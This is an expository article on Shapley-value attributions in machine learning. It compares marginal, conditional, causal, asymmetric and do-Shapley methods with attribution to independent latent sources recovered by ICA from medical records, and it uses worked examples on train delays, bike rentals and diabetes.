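# Shapley attributions over latent independent sources as causal explanations of a model's predictions

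## Shapley attributions, structural causal models and latent sources

A Shapley attribution splits one prediction of a machine learning model among the model's inputs. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s to share a group's earnings among its members. Most people who use it on prediction models attribute predictions to measured variables, such as a patient's age or a blood test. A smaller group of researchers, working mainly with medical records, first breaks the measured variables down into statistically independent hidden factors, called latent sources, and attributes the prediction to those instead. They then interpret the attributions as a list of causes.

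A hypothetical patient's chest scan shows a nodule, a small spot on the lung that could be an early cancer or harmless. A model takes in the patient's record and returns a high probability of malignancy, and a chart divides that prediction among several latent sources. One looks to clinicians like chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), one looks like nicotine dependence, and one is named "indeterminate pulmonary nodule". Lasko, Stead and colleagues (2025) trained such a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, described in *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence*. All three sources were among the twenty that contributed most to its predictions of malignancy.

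These sources may cause the prediction, the disease, both or neither. COPD may well cause both, since doctors have independent reasons to think that it raises the risk of lung cancer. Lasko and colleagues found that the "indeterminate pulmonary nodule" source had become a stand-in for how short a patient's record was, with a step up in predicted risk below a certain length. A short record can change the model's output, but it doesn't cause cancer. A source may also contribute to the disease without the model having learned to use it, in which case it has no bar on the chart. A source with a bar may cause neither, because some versions of the calculation give credit to an input that the model ignores if that input is correlated with one it uses.

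### The Shapley value

In Shapley's setting there is a set $N$ of $n$ players, who can form any coalition $T$. A value function $v$ assigns to each coalition the amount it would earn on its own. Player $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is what player $i$ adds by joining coalition $T$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $T$ are already present when $i$ arrives, if the players arrive one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of $i$ is therefore the average of what $i$ adds over all orders of arrival.

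Several groups had already applied Shapley values to prediction models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought the methods together under the name SHAP. The players are the model's inputs, and $v(T)$ is the prediction expected from knowing only the inputs in $T$. So $v(\emptyset)$ is the baseline, usually the average prediction over some reference population, and $v(N)$ is the prediction itself. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so values must be filled in, and the attributions can depend on whether these values are drawn from the missing inputs' overall distribution (marginal attribution) or from their distribution given the known inputs (conditional attribution).

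An example with two players and invented numbers: a model has two yes-or-no inputs, smoking and asbestos exposure, which occur independently of each other, each in half of the population. Its predicted risk of cancer is 4% with neither, 12% with smoking alone, 8% with asbestos alone and 40% with both. The baseline is the average of the four, 16%. For a smoker whose asbestos exposure is unknown, the expected prediction is halfway between 12% and 40%, so 26%. For someone with asbestos exposure and unknown smoking it is 24%. A patient with both then gets these attributions, in percentage points:

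| Order of arrival | Smoking adds | Asbestos adds |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 26 − 16 = 10 | 40 − 26 = 14 |
| Asbestos first | 40 − 24 = 16 | 24 − 16 = 8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13 | 11 |

The two values add up to 24, which is the prediction of 40 minus the baseline of 16. This always holds. Every order of arrival starts at the baseline and ends at the full prediction, so the steps along the way must sum to the difference, and averaging over orders does not change that:

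$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset) = \text{prediction} - \text{baseline}.$$

Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. The attributions therefore depend on the reference population as much as on the patient. If the reference population consists only of smokers, the baseline rises to 26%, and the same patient gets 0 points for smoking and 14 for asbestos.

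For a linear model with independent inputs the averaging drops out. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out, the attribution to input $i$ is then $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the input's coefficient times its distance from its mean. (Lundberg and Lee print the baseline of a linear model as its intercept, which is right only if the inputs' average contributions cancel out, for example because every mean is zero.)

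*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) lists two other rules for dividing a payoff, the core and the nucleolus. The usual argument for Shapley's rule is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that, among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley values also give zero to an absent input and never lower an input's share when the model changes so that the input contributes more. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley's rule for dividing a number, but the conditions all concern the model's output, not the disease.

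Clinical researchers often caution that Shapley attributions are not causal effects. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, a study that predicts calcium deposits in the coronary arteries from health check-ups, ranks age, sex and high blood pressure highest but describes the rankings as "model-attribution results rather than causal effects". It says this is partly because several predictors were correlated, so the information they share can influence each one's contribution. *Decoding the genomic symphony*, a review of machine learning for brain disorders, expresses the same reservation about SHAP on ordinary models.

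### Structural causal models

To say what a causal effect would be, one needs a model of how the variables come about. A structural causal model gives each observed feature $X_i$ as a function of its direct causes, or parents, $PA_i$, and of its own source $S_i$:

$$X_i = f_i(PA_i, S_i).$$

The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to $X_i$ and may not contain loops. The sources have no causes inside the model and are independent of one another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) explains that they must be independent because, if two sources were dependent, another variable would have to cause the dependence, and the model would be incomplete without it.

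Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, use three trains as an illustration, where a delay of the first holds up the second and a delay of the second holds up the third. In a simplified version, half of the first train's delay passes to the second and all of the second's passes to the third:

$$X_1 = S_1, \qquad X_2 = 0.5\,X_1 + S_2, \qquad X_3 = X_2 + S_3.$$

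Here $X_i$ is the delay of train $i$ in minutes, and $S_i$ is the part of that delay arising on the train's own stretch of track.

An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. For example, do$(X_2 = 16)$ replaces the second equation with $X_2 = 16$ and leaves the others unchanged. This is different from observing that $X_2$ is 16. A passenger who sees the second train arrive 16 minutes late has reason to think that the first was late too, but a dispatcher who holds the second train for 16 minutes does not make the first one late.

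The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which the literature on latent sources uses heavily. Examples about heart failure from Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the rungs. The first rung is association, such as how probable heart failure is given this patient's blood pressure. The second is intervention, such as how that probability would change if we got the patient to exercise regularly. The third is counterfactuals, such as whether this patient, who did have heart failure, would have had it after taking up exercise a year earlier. A purely statistical model can answer only the first kind of question. Answering the third kind requires the full set of equations, because one has to hold the patient's own source values fixed while changing something else.

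### Writing every variable in terms of the sources

Because the graph has no loops, one can always get rid of the observed features on the right-hand side. Substituting the first train's equation into the second, and the result into the third, gives

$$X_2 = 0.5\,S_1 + S_2, \qquad X_3 = 0.5\,S_1 + S_2 + S_3.$$

The variables in any structural causal model, linear or not, can be written as functions of the sources. Janzing and colleagues write the target as $X_n = F_n(S_1, \dots, S_n)$ and treat it as the joint effect of independent causes. If the model includes the outcome $Y$, then $Y$ is also a function of the sources, including one of its own.

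Attribution to a source measures something different from attribution to the feature it enters. Suppose that on one day $S_1 = 20$, $S_2 = 6$ and $S_3 = 1$, so the trains are 20, 16 and 17 minutes late. If the second train had run on time, the third would have been 1 minute late, an improvement of 16. If the second train had only added no delay of its own, it would still have inherited 10 minutes from the first, and the third would have been 11 minutes late, an improvement of 6. Janzing and colleagues call the second kind of contribution intrinsic and argue that it is often more useful to whoever has to fix the timetable, because the second train did not cause the other 10 minutes.

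Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease*, applied this approach to medicine. They describe disease as a shock to one variable of an otherwise healthy system, where the shock is an unusual value of a source. Its effects spread to everything downstream and eventually produce symptoms and a diagnosis. Treating only a variable close to the diagnosis may leave the root cause in place. Engineers have used the same idea to study faults. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) describes a method that expresses an abnormal reading as a function of all the upstream noise terms and gives each a Shapley share of the reading's outlier score.

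Nothing in the model causes $S_2$, and it is independent of the other sources, so learning that $S_2 = 6$ and setting $S_2$ to 6 lead to the same expectations about everything else in the model. The passenger and the dispatcher therefore expect the same things, which is generally not true for observed features. This equivalence is the main argument for reading attributions to sources as causal. Janzing and colleagues admit that nobody can directly set a variable that nobody can observe, so they propose intervening on the feature instead. In the train example, the dispatcher would look at the delay the second train has inherited, then dispatch it with that delay plus a freshly drawn amount of its own.

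A second difficulty is that the data may not determine the sources. Let $X$ be a fair coin flip, and let a second, hidden fair coin flip determine whether $Y$ copies $X$ or reverses it. The observed data would look the same if $Y$ were a separate fair coin flip, unaffected by $X$. Yet the method of Janzing and colleagues attributes half a bit of the uncertainty about $Y$ to $X$ under the first model and none under the second. Recovering the sources from observational data therefore requires further assumptions, and the clinical work assumes that the equations are linear and the sources are not Gaussian.

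With linear equations, all the substitutions fit into one line. If the matrix $B$ holds the direct effects of the features on each other, the model is $X = BX + S$, and solving for $X$ gives

$$X = AS, \qquad A = (I - B)^{-1}.$$

In words, every observed feature is a weighted sum of the sources, and the mixing matrix $A$ holds the weights. For the trains,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

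Column $j$ is the signature of source $j$. According to the first column, one extra minute of delay arising on the first train's track makes the three trains 1, 0.5 and 0.5 minutes later. In a data set, $X$ has a row for each feature and a column for each record, and the matching column of $S$ holds that record's source expressions. Lasko and colleagues had 9,195 features and 630,000 snapshots of patient records, but used only 2,000 sources because of computing limits. The theory starts with one source for each feature, and their model no longer has that pairing.

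### The procedure and the claim

*A tutorial on discovering and quantifying the effect of latent causal sources* (Barbero-Mota, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole procedure for electronic health records. Researchers turn each patient's scattered laboratory results, billing codes, medications and demographic data into continuous curves, sample the curves at random times and stack the samples into $X$. Independent component analysis (ICA), an algorithm for finding independent non-Gaussian sources, splits $X$ into $A$ and $S$. The researchers then train an ordinary supervised model, such as a random forest, on a smaller group of patients whose outcome $Y$ they know, to predict $Y$ from the source expressions alone. They compute Shapley values for each prediction and interpret each value as the causal effect of one source on that patient's outcome. Clinicians look at the signatures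 to work out what the sources might be.

The last reading goes beyond standard practice. Barbero-Mota and colleagues accept that SHAP values usually measure association, but they write that when the inputs are latent sources, "independence among predictors moves up SHAP values from rung 1" of Pearl's ladder, so that the values quantify causal effects. They even call these values individual treatment effects, the term trial statisticians use for the difference a treatment makes to one person. Strobl's earlier paper, *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2023), aimed at the third rung. It defined the total that Shapley values divide as $P(D \mid e) - P(D)$, the probability of disease given the patient's source values minus the probability in the population. That total concerns the disease itself, though in practice a fitted model has to estimate it.

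Independence deals with the worry in the coronary study, because independent predictors share no information that could blur their contributions. It is less clear that independence justifies a causal interpretation. Two sources can be independent of each other while one shares a hidden common cause with the disease. That source could then receive a large Shapley value even though changing it would do nothing for the patient. Barbero-Mota and colleagues therefore also assume that the outcome has no effect on the other variables in the model, and they need a condition on confounding, which Lasko and colleagues spell out as the absence of any unobserved variable that affects both a single source and the outcome.

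## Attributing a prediction to sources instead of observed features

To compute Shapley values, a researcher first has to choose the players, which are usually the measured features that the model takes as inputs. If the sources are the players instead, the same prediction is divided differently. Several other proposals keep the features as players but account for how the features cause one another. A small linear example shows how much the resulting attributions can differ.

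### Five ways to divide one prediction

Two observed features depend on two sources:

$$X_1 = S_1, \qquad X_2 = 2X_1 + S_2.$$

Both sources have mean zero, and the model predicts $f = 3X_2$. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) analyse a general form of this set-up in *Causal Shapley Values* and suggest bike rental as an illustration. In that example, $X_1$ is the season, $X_2$ is the temperature and $f$ is the predicted number of rentals, all expressed as differences from their averages. The model uses the temperature and ignores the season. $S_2$ is how much warmer the day is than usual for the season.

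On one day, $S_1 = 1$ and $S_2 = 0.5$, so $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 2.5$ and $f = 7.5$. Each Shapley value is again an average over the two orders of arrival. Every method below starts at the baseline of 0 and ends at 7.5, so the methods can differ only in the value they give to each player alone and in the orders they allow.

In marginal attribution, when only the season is known, we fix $X_1 = 1$ and draw the temperature from its overall distribution, which has mean zero, so the expected prediction is 0. When only the temperature is known, the expected prediction is 7.5. Adding the season doesn't change the expected prediction, whether it is added first or second, so the attributions are (0, 7.5).

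In conditional attribution, we draw the temperature from days on which $X_1 = 1$. It averages 2 on those days, so the expected prediction is 6. The season adds 6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 3. The temperature adds 7.5 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so its attribution is 4.5.

To compute causal Shapley values, Heskes and colleagues set a feature instead of observing it. Under do$(X_1 = 1)$ the second equation still holds, the temperature averages 2, and the expected prediction is again 6. Under do$(X_2 = 2.5)$ the expected prediction is 7.5. The attributions are (3, 4.5), the same as before.

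In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige use conditional expectations but count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Here the only such order puts season first, which gives attributions of (6, 1.5).

Substituting the equations into the model gives $f = 3(2S_1 + S_2) = 6S_1 + 3S_2$ in terms of the sources. $S_1$ adds 6 and $S_2$ adds 1.5 in either order.

| Method | First player alone | Second player alone | Attributions |
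|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, on features | 0 | 7.5 | (0, 7.5) |
| Conditional, on features | 6 | 7.5 | (3, 4.5) |
| Causal, on features | 6 | 7.5 | (3, 4.5) |
| Asymmetric, on features | 6 | not used | (6, 1.5) |
| Sources | 6 | 1.5 | (6, 1.5) |

Each of these values is calculated correctly, but the methods measure different things. Marginal attribution measures how the model's output changes when its inputs are changed directly. Changing the season input has no effect on the output, so the season gets zero. Conditional attribution measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction, and the season is informative because it is associated with temperature. Causal Shapley values measure how the expected prediction would change if someone set the feature in the world, including through its effects on other features. Asymmetric Shapley values measure what a feature adds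 once its causes are known. Attribution to sources measures what each independent source adds, so the 1.5 is the contribution of the day being warmer than usual for its season.

A zero also means different things under different methods, as *Null importance* (2026) points out. The marginal zero for the season means that the function does not use it. A causal Shapley value is zero if intervening on the feature never changes the expected prediction, whatever other features one has set. (The reverse does not follow, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out.)

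On a cool day in high summer, with $S_1 = 2$ and $S_2 = -1.5$, the temperature is again 2.5 and the prediction 7.5. The marginal attributions are therefore still (0, 7.5), but the source attributions are now 12 for $S_1$ and −4.5 for $S_2$. Heskes and colleagues found a similar pattern with a tree-based model of real bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, which is low for October and high for December. Marginal Shapley values explained both days in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values strongly emphasized the season, and causal Shapley values fell in between.

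Conditional and causal values agree in the small example because the season has no causes in the model and $f$ uses only the temperature. They would differ if $X_2$ caused $X_1$ instead, with the same joint distribution. Heskes and colleagues suggest the example of predicting hotel occupancy, where $X_2$ is the season, $X_1$ is the temperature, and the prediction depends on the season. Setting the temperature does not change the season, so the causal values become (0, 7.5). The conditional values stay at (3, 4.5) because they depend only on the joint distribution. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which $X$ causes $M$, $M$ causes $Y$, and $M$ is predicted from the other two. With causal values, the cause $X$ gets 0.375 of the total of 0.5 and the effect $Y$ gets 0.125. With conditional values, the split is about 0.31 to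 0.19, because observing $Y$ gives information about $X$ that setting $Y$ would not.

### The linear formulas

The formula for linear models with independent inputs also gives the marginal attributions when the inputs are correlated. For $f = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i X_i$, feature $i$ gets

$$\beta_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}X_i).$$

When the feature joins a coalition, only one term of the sum changes, as the feature's observed value replaces its mean. The sum changes by the same amount for every coalition, so averaging over coalitions is unnecessary.

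To get the attribution to sources, substitute $X = AS$. The prediction becomes $\beta_0 + \beta^\top A S$, and source $j$ gets

$$(A^\top\beta)_j\,(s_j - \mathbb{E}S_j), \qquad (A^\top\beta)_j = \sum_i A_{ij}\,\beta_i.$$

The coefficient of a source is its signature weighted by the model's coefficients. It adds up everything that one unit of the source does to the prediction through all the features it reaches. In the example,

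$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^\top\beta = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

which gives $6 \times 1 = 6$ and $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. If researchers train a linear model directly on the source expressions, its fitted coefficients take the place of $A^\top\beta$. The unit of a source does not matter. Doubling every expression of a source halves its signature, and the product stays the same.

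Conditional attributions have no such simple form when features are correlated. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the formula for two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\Bigl(x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,x_2\Bigr) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2 x_1.$$

If the model ignores the first feature ($\beta_1 = 0$), that feature still gets an attribution of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2 x_1$. If $\rho = 0$, only $\beta_1 x_1$ remains, which is the marginal attribution. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) makes the same point for any number of features. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own value, but this no longer holds when the features are correlated.

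### The dispute over marginal and conditional attribution

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal expectations are the right quantity and that efforts to "improve" the approximation were a mistake.

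Their argument separates the true features of an object from the numbers that go into the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but only the numbers cause the output. One can type a different temperature into a program without changing the weather. If someone sets the inputs in a coalition $T$ by hand, those inputs lose their connection with the true features, and the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution. The expected output is then

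$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{do}(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})],$$

where $\bar T$ stands for the inputs outside $T$. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. So marginal attribution is a causal attribution, with the algorithm as the causal system, and it needs no knowledge of how the true features affect one another. This is why many papers call marginal values "interventional", a name that invites confusion with the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues.

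Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum propose a simple test that conditional Shapley values fail. Two binary inputs always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the algorithm returns the first input, $f = x_1$. When both are 1, learning only the second input raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because it reveals the first. The second input therefore gets a conditional attribution of 0.25, although the algorithm never uses it and its marginal attribution is 0.

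They also compared marginal and conditional Shapley values numerically on linear models, including models of randomly chosen features from a data set of 10,299 smartphone motion records, and the marginal values came closer to the true attributions. This result was almost guaranteed, because they took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}X_j)$ as the true attribution, with $\alpha_j$ the coefficient, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The comparison shows how far conditional values can differ from marginal ones, but it does not show which of the two a user should want.

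*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the classifier doesn't use, merely because it is correlated with one that the classifier does use. Adding redundant copies of a feature also changes how these values divide credit. Features of program files overlap heavily, so an analyst could end up investigating a part of the file that played no role in the classification.

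Critics object to marginal values because computing them runs the model on inputs that cannot occur. In Frye and colleagues' example from census data, a record of someone who never married can be given the relationship "husband". The model was not trained on such records, so its output for them may be arbitrary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland argued against marginal values in risk management, where such values could give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that marginal attribution corresponds to an intervention in a world with no dependencies between features, and that the impossible inputs it generates may mislead.

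Rozenfeld favors marginal attribution, arguing that conditional attribution treats correlation as causation in both directions. In the example, the attributions are (6, 1.5) if the season comes first and (0, 7.5) if the temperature comes first. The conditional attribution is their average, (3, 4.5). A Shapley value for two players is always an average over both orders, so the arithmetic alone doesn't prove an error, but it shows that a conditional attribution contains no information about which feature causes the other.

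The choice between marginal and conditional sampling can change which features look important. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared feature rankings under marginal and approximately conditional sampling. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) was 0.80 to 0.82 on insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 on California house prices. Strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, changed rank the most. The paper keeps marginal sampling as its default and recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated, which seems sensible for anyone who has to attribute predictions to observed features instead of sources.

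But neither method helps much in finding causes in the world. Marginal attribution gives the season no credit, however strongly the season drives the temperature. Heskes and colleagues criticize it for ignoring root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers. Conditional attribution gives the season some credit, but it would do the same if the season and the temperature merely shared a hidden common cause.

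### Why the dispute disappears for sources

The two kinds of attribution are equal whenever the players are independent. To see this, let the players be $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, let $z_T$ be the known values of those in coalition $T$, and let $u$ stand for possible values of the rest. The two value functions are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(T) = \int f(z_T, u)\,p(u \mid z_T)\,du, \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(T) = \int f(z_T, u)\,p(u)\,du.$$

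If the players are jointly independent, then $p(u \mid z_T) = p(u)$ for every coalition $T$, so the two integrals are equal. The Shapley formula depends only on $v$, so the attributions are also equal. The proof does not assume that $f$ is linear.

Joint independence is stronger than pairwise independence. If a third variable records whether two fair coin flips match, any two of the three variables are independent, but together they determine the third. Given two of the values, conditional attribution would fill in the third correctly, whereas marginal attribution could get it wrong.

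Setting the sources gives the same value function as observing them, just as the passenger and the dispatcher in the train example expected the same things. A reviewer of the NeurIPS 2020 paper on causal Shapley values asked why it makes sense to intervene on the features in the coalition at all, when the purpose is only to simulate a model without the others. A researcher who uses sources does not have to answer this question, because either choice gives the same numbers.

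With independent sources, a researcher no longer has to choose between a method that may credit unused inputs and one that may invent impossible inputs. A source that the model does not use gets zero. Any values that the sources take separately can also occur together, so filling in missing values at random does not create impossible inputs such as a never-married husband. Heskes and colleagues note that conditional and causal values can take much more computation than marginal ones, but with independent sources the marginal calculation gives all three. The crudest shortcut, drawing each missing input separately from its own distribution, also becomes exact. For correlated features, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns that this shortcut makes the problem of impossible inputs worse, although the analysts in its study rated the resulting explanations the clearest.

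The attribution assumes that the sources are independent, which depends on how well an algorithm has recovered them. It explains only the model's prediction, and a causal claim about the outcome needs further justification.

### Causal methods that keep the features

A hospital might reasonably prefer attributions to blood pressure and smoking over attributions to unnamed factors. If causal Shapley values or a related method explained the causes equally well, there would be little reason to attribute predictions to sources.

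Asymmetric Shapley values require the least causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues drop Shapley's symmetry condition, which requires equal credit for features that contribute equally to every coalition, so they can give some orders of arrival more weight than others. Counting only the orders in which causes come before effects favours root causes, while counting only the reverse orders favours immediate causes. They tested the first option on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The only causal knowledge they used was that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, and accounted for roughly 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. The model relied on marital status, occupation and working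 hours, which sex predicts.

Do-Shapley values are based on interventions on the features. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, derived them as the only measure that satisfies a set of conditions for causal contributions. The value function, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(X_T = x_T)]$, has the same form as that of Heskes and colleagues, but $Y$ is the target variable of a structural causal model instead of a prediction model's output. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate the advantage with a model of salaries based on age, education and seniority, in which education affects seniority. Marginal attribution ignores that effect when it considers education alone. Conditional attribution includes it but also changes the employee's age,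 which education does not affect. An intervention on education changes seniority but not age.

Do-Shapley values have been hard to compute because each coalition needs its own causal estimate. Parafita and colleagues train a single structural causal model on the data and use it to simulate all the interventions. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, use the fact that many interventions are redundant. In the bike example, setting the season makes no difference once the temperature is set. Grouping coalitions that differ only in redundant interventions allows an exact calculation in time proportional to the number of groups, which is between n and 2^n for n features, depending on the graph. They also prove that if the data determine the effect of intervening on each feature alone, the data also determine the effects for all coalitions.

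Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, estimate the causal graph from data instead of getting it from experts. They multiply each feature's Shapley value by the feature's estimated share of the total causal effect on the target, then rescale the results to add up to the prediction minus the baseline. In the bike example, suppose the method has found the correct graph and temperature affects actual rentals with the same coefficient of 3 as in the model. The season's total effect is then 6 and the temperature's is 3, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. They turn the Shapley values (3, 4.5) into (2, 1.5), which rescaling turns into about (4.3, 3.2). It is hard to say what these two numbers measure. Rescaling can also reverse the signs of the attributions, as when weights of 0.2 and 0.8 turn 3 and −2 into 0.6 and −1.6, and restoring their sum to 1 gives −0.6 and 1.6.

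In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) use counterfactuals, the third rung of Pearl's ladder. They hold a record's own source values fixed and ask how the target would have differed if some features had taken their values from another record drawn at random. Among other things, they require that a feature receive zero if it could not have affected the target in any way consistent with the observations. In the bike example, with the prediction as the target, the counterfactual values are again (3, 4.5). The prediction would have been 1.5 on average without the season's contribution, a difference of 6, and 0 without the temperature's, a difference of 7.5.

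The 4.5 illustrates a limitation that these feature-based methods share. Janzing and colleagues, in their paper on the three trains, consider a feature that only copies its cause. If $S_2$ is always 0, the temperature is exactly twice the season. On a day with $S_1 = 1$ the prediction is 6, and causal Shapley values give 3 to the season and 3 to the temperature. The temperature gets half the credit, although it contributed nothing of its own, because in one of the two orders it is set before the season. Attribution to sources gives 6 to $S_1$ and 0 to $S_2$. The causal Shapley values are not mistaken, since setting the temperature would change the prediction, but the even split is a reason not to use them to find where a deviation began.

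Another problem arises when the thing to be predicted causes some of the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

A model predicts whether a patient has diabetes from a glucose reading and the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast. Breakfast doesn't affect whether the patient has diabetes, but a good model predicts a lower risk after a large one because the meal accounts for part of a high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates look protective, and Martin and Haufe find that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues do too. Martin and Haufe's own variant, which observes the feature under study while intervening on all the others, gives carbohydrates an attribution of zero, but its attributions no longer add up to the prediction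 minus the baseline.

Attribution to sources also gives zero to the source of $C$ here, and it preserves the sum of the attributions. The best prediction depends on the two features only through $G - 0.4\,C$, the part of the glucose reading that breakfast does not explain. In a model of the two features, that part is the source of $G$ and is independent of $C$. The source of $C$ drops out of the formula, so the source of $G$ receives the entire attribution, although it contains the effect of the diabetes and does not cause the diabetes.

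### When sources interact

In the bike example, asymmetric Shapley values and attribution to sources both gave (6, 1.5). If the two methods always agreed, knowing the causal order would be enough, and there would be no need to recover the sources.

Asymmetric Shapley values of the features agree with Shapley values of the sources whenever the prediction is a sum of separate functions of the sources, which includes every linear model. If each source can be worked out from its feature and that feature's parents, then when causes are added before their effects, knowing the features added so far is the same as knowing their sources. Each feature therefore adds what its source adds, so asymmetric values are also attributions to sources. They average only over the causal orders, while the Shapley values of the sources average over all orders, but the order makes no difference when the contributions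 simply add up.

Shapley values over sources and asymmetric Shapley values over features differ when the sources interact. For the same record, $S_1 = 1$ and $S_2 = 0.5$, a model that returns $f = S_1 S_2$, or $X_1(X_2 - 2X_1)$ in terms of the features, predicts 0.5, and the baseline is 0. If only one source is known, the expected prediction is 0 because the other source has mean zero. The source added second therefore contributes the whole 0.5, and averaging over both orders gives 0.25 to each source. Asymmetric values use only the causal order, in which $X_1$ comes first, so they give 0 to $X_1$ and 0.5 to $X_2$.

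The even split seems preferable here, since neither source has any effect on the expected prediction without the other. The asymmetric answer depends entirely on which feature comes later. Heskes and colleagues show how fragile this makes it, using a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the prediction is 1, each input gets 1/4. If the first input is then assumed to precede the second in the causal order, without having any effect on it, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even though the data and the model are the same. A doctor who wants to credit the earliest event in a disease may still have reasons to use a causal order, but when features interact, the earliest event can get no credit.

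### What each method must know

| Method | What a researcher needs besides the model and a sample of records |
|---|---|
| Marginal | Nothing |
| Conditional | The distribution of the missing features given the known ones |
| Asymmetric | The same, and at least part of the causal order |
| Causal Shapley values | The same, and which correlations come from hidden common causes |
| Do-Shapley values | The full causal graph, and data that determine the effect of each intervention |
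| Sources, from structural equations | The causal graph and the equations |
| Sources, from a decomposition of the data | The source expressions |

The requirements in the middle of the table are hard to meet in medicine. Frye and colleagues note that machine learning data sets often have hundreds or thousands of features and that a full causal model of them is extremely rare. Evaluations often avoid this problem. In the synthetic benchmark of *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), for example, causal Shapley values use the true structural causal model, which hospital databases do not include.

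The sources can be obtained in two ways. Janzing and colleagues start from a causal graph, fit an equation for each feature and take the residual as its source. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) states that this requires being able to isolate each feature's noise from its parents. Janzing and colleagues remark that only an ordinary Shapley calculation then remains. The clinical researchers skip the graph and obtain $A$ and $S$ directly from the data with ICA. The attribution formula $(A^\top\beta)_j(s_j - \mathbb{E}S_j)$ contains no arrows, and it does not matter which source belongs to which feature. Avoiding a causal graph is attractive when there are thousands of billing codes and laboratory values, but the method then relies on assumptions about linearity, independence and hidden common causes instead. These assumptions can be wrong without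 any visible sign in the attributions.

### Sources have no names

Unlike observed features, which have names such as "temperature" or "creatinine", a source has only a signature and a value for each record. In the bike example, the first source has signature $(1, 2)$ and raises both the season variable and the temperature, while the second has signature $(0, 1)$ and raises only the temperature. Someone might correctly guess from this what the sources are, but the mathematics doesn't include their names, so the attributions of 6 and 1.5 would be the same if the guess were wrong.

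When the graph is known and each feature has one source, the source of $X_2$ has a standard description as whatever affects $X_2$ without coming through its parents. The Vanderbilt model has far fewer sources than features, so this description isn't available, and clinicians have to interpret each signature from the features with the largest weights. One source had the plausible clinical name "indeterminate pulmonary nodule" but turned out to track the length of a patient's record. Frye and colleagues point out that raw features may not be easy to interpret either. A billing code can reflect a disease, a suspected disease or a hospital's accounting, but a reader can at least look up its official meaning.

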